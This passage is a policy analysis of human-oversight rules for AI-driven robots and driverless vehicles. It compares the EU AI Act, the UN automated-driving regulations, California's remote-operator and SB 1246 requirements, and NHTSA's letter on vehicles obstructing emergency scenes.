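The first two rows cover fewer systems than they may seem to. A VLM that shuts a gas valve when it detects a leak is probably a safety component, while one that only drafts maintenance reports probably isn't. A program that assigns rescue teams after a flood could be high-risk even if aviation law covers the drone that took the pictures.

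A grace period also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. If regulators don't treat a new model as a significant change, an older inspection service could stay exempt for years while its supplier keeps replacing the cloud model that inspectors rely on.

The Omnibus's largest change for robots was to move machinery to a different part of the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that makers of machines with AI safety components had faced overlapping duties under the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The change removes most of that overlap. The Machinery Regulation has its own provisions on oversight. For example, autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop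 it, restart it or move it to a safe position. These provisions deal with what supervisors can see and control, and much less with whether supervisors trust the machine too much.

### The UN rules on automated driving

EU vehicle law draws heavily on UN regulations. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for systems that handle all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The other version is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect in such a country only if the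 country writes it into national law. Neither version covers assisted driving like Li Auto's, in which a person at the wheel has to correct the car.

The rules require the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The main document is a safety case. California DMV's draft rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define this as a structured argument supported by evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for school buses and support the claim with simulations, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety data.

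When the automated system can't continue, it must fall back to what the final text calls a mitigated risk condition. Some systems may instead hand control to a fallback user, who must be ready to drive. The rules therefore include criteria for checking readiness, such as whether the person has looked at the relevant parts of the road and instruments.

In spring 2026, members of the working group that drafted the rules proposed guidance on testing such handovers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One proposal is that manufacturers should test people who resemble the expected users, not only engineers, and justify the number of participants. Another, on tests of the fallback response, dropped references to user numbers and statistical methods. The guidance creates no new obligations, so manufacturers may have considerable freedom in deciding how many people to test.

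The rules have a larger gap when it comes to oversight from outside the car. In May 2026, the working group listed remote assistance among the topics that the original versions do not address. Yet a British proposal for the guidance would let manufacturers use remote intervention to meet the requirement that cars respond to police and other road-safety officials. A manufacturer could then rely on remote staff to comply with a rule that sets no standard for their training, number or speed.

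The safety case may partly fill the gap, since a manufacturer can hardly show that a car is safe without considering the people the car depends on. But an authority would have to judge each company's remote operation without a common standard. The group has asked for three more years to work on its list.

### California's deadlines

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to run a commercial service, a company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Heavy vehicles need ten times as many miles in each phase. The company also has to describe its safety case and meet licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. These standards are the same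 for testing and commercial service.

The company doesn't have to submit all the evidence behind its safety case. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the evidence may be extensive and highly technical, so the company describes how the evidence supports its argument. This keeps the review manageable, but officials may not see the raw results that would reveal a weak test.

Since 1 July 2026, state law has also required companies with driverless vehicles to run an emergency telephone line. A remote operator must answer police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials standing next to a vehicle must be able to reach an operator just as quickly through a device in it. Heavy trucks are exempt from this last requirement.

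Lawmakers passed this requirement in 2024, mainly because driverless cars had been stopping in the road and blocking traffic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). It had not yet taken effect when Waymo left one emergency call on hold for 53 minutes during the San Francisco blackout. The 30-second limit covers only the time until someone answers. The law also requires that person to have situational awareness of all the company's vehicles on public roads. Nobody could closely follow thousands of cars at once, so in practice the operator will need a display that quickly finds the right car.

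Officials can also order vehicles to leave or avoid an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet, but it doesn't have to clear the area in that time. A car at 30 km/h could travel a kilometre before the instruction reaches it, so its own ability to recognize flashing lights and hoses still matters.

### SB 1246 and the missing limit on vehicles per operator

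On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a further law, SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. It keeps the existing deadlines and adds duties in several areas:

- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence that is valid in California for that class of vehicle.
- Companies need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that their own planning identifies. They also need enough staff to respond immediately when someone requests remote support.
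- Local technicians must set out immediately after a crash, when a vehicle blocks traffic or when emergency officials request them. They must be able to move or tow the vehicle.
- If a shared failure affects many vehicles, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where they are and what state they are in.

The law's introductory findings call for everyone who gives remote input to a car to be in the United States, to avoid communication delays. The binding section applies this requirement only to remote drivers, so Waymo could keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. The distinction is defensible because a short delay matters far more for steering than for answering a question.

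Lawmakers dropped the proposed limit on vehicles per operator. The first version of the California Legislature's *SB 1246* would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. By May, lawmakers had relaxed this to one for every five. In June, the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio, and a week later the bill summary in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) listed none. The enacted text has none either, although GovBuddy's own summary at the top of its page still describes a ratio of one to three.

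Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that the remote operator is the nearest human when a car has no driver, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. If all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles were on the road, one person for every five vehicles would mean 600 people on duty, compared with the roughly 70 Waymo reported.

The committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell in which supervisors performed best with five vehicles and could briefly handle up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene. The original ratio of one to three could therefore have made supervision worse. However, the study examined continuous watching, whereas Waymo's assistants answer separate requests from a shared pool. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*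 that the ratio ignored measures such as requests per hour. That objection is sound, because a car that asks for help once a day needs much less human time than one that asks every ten minutes.

The committee also argued that the same research found higher ratios safe. But as the committee describes it, the study supports brief peaks of nine vehicles, far below Waymo's average of about 43 per assistant. The better argument for dropping the ratio is that it measured the wrong thing, but lawmakers did not replace it with a limit on how long cars wait for answers to their own requests.

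The new capacity duty comes closest to addressing the real problem, but it has two weaknesses. First, the company estimates its own peak demand, so an optimistic estimate lowers the requirement. Second, the staffing duty has an exception for mobile-network failures beyond the company's control. A large power cut could disable traffic lights and parts of the network at the same time, so the exception might apply when cars need the most help.

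Enforcement is also uneven. Local governments can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician as required, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Those penalties don't cover a failure to maintain enough remote capacity. For most vehicles, the company instead has to certify that it complies before the DMV will renew or expand its permit.

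Companies will have to report technicians' response times and blocked roads every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries for each manufacturer. An earlier version would also have required them to report how often remote staff exercised control, but lawmakers removed that provision, so the law won't settle the dispute over how much human help the cars need.

### The US regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented several cases of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that Waymo was clearly the target.

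NHTSA rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and calls the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. It thus treats the problem as a defect in the vehicle, which a company can't excuse by pointing to a slow remote operator. This is the right starting point, because an ambulance may lose valuable time even if someone answers the emergency line within 30 seconds.

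The letter sets no performance standard. It asks developers to focus their resources on the problem, announces meetings with them by the end of July and warns of enforcement if they do not address significant safety concerns. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun work on performance standards and new safety guidance. A federal bill would require minimum standards for how vehicles support first responders, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says it is unlikely to advance in this Congress.

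### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who must oversee | With what powers | How fast | With what proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14, from December 2027 | People the deployer assigns | Override outputs, stop the system | No figure | Provider's assessment and documentation |
| UN rules | A fallback user in some vehicles; no standard for remote assistants | Take over the driving | No figure for remote help | Safety case, audit, tests and monitoring |
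| California, now | Remote operators | Immobilize the vehicle or have it moved | 30 seconds to answer, two minutes to instruct the fleet | Safety case, company certification and reports |
| SB 1246, from July 2028 | Also local technicians | Move or tow the vehicle on site | Immediate response and dispatch | Also quarterly records and public statistics |
| NHTSA letter | Nobody specified | None specified | No figure | Meetings with developers |

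Of these regimes, only California's sets deadlines in seconds and minutes, but they measure how fast a person responds, not whether the response is right. The UN rules require the most evidence about the vehicle but don't cover the remote assistant. Although Article 14 covers people's understanding and over-reliance most directly, it won't apply to most of the robots and vehicles that can injure someone.

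### Whether oversight duties shift the blame

A duty to oversee a machine can make a person responsible for harm they could not prevent. A company could give an operator a training certificate and a stop button, then treat any accident as the operator's failure. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter gives a related warning that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it.

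After the Tempe crash, prosecutors declined to charge Uber and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although the NTSB had found fault with both. The case only partly supports the objection, because an attentive operator would have had time to respond. The objection is much stronger for a remote supervisor, because even a diligent one could not stop a car in time if a child stepped into the road just ahead.

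Defenders of these laws can reply that the main duties fall on companies. Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. In California, the manufacturer must answer the emergency line, provide the staff and pay the penalties, and police send the company notices of traffic violations. The UN rules also require the manufacturer to prove that its vehicle is safe. A company that gives its staff too little time to prevent harm should therefore find it hard to argue it has met these duties.

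The reply is convincing about who owes the duty, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An operator's wrong answer leaves a clear record, but it may take months to discover that the images were poorly chosen or the staffing plan was unrealistic. Companies also control what happens to their staff after an error. Waymo, for example, withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake. That may be reasonable if the assistant was careless, but it doesn't fix a misleading picture.

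A company could test whether the assistant or the system caused a mistake by showing the same case, with the same images and time limit, to several other trained assistants during their normal work. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the first assistant may need more training. If most of them make the same mistake, replacing the first assistant won't prevent it from happening again, and the company should change the question, the images or the car's behaviour.
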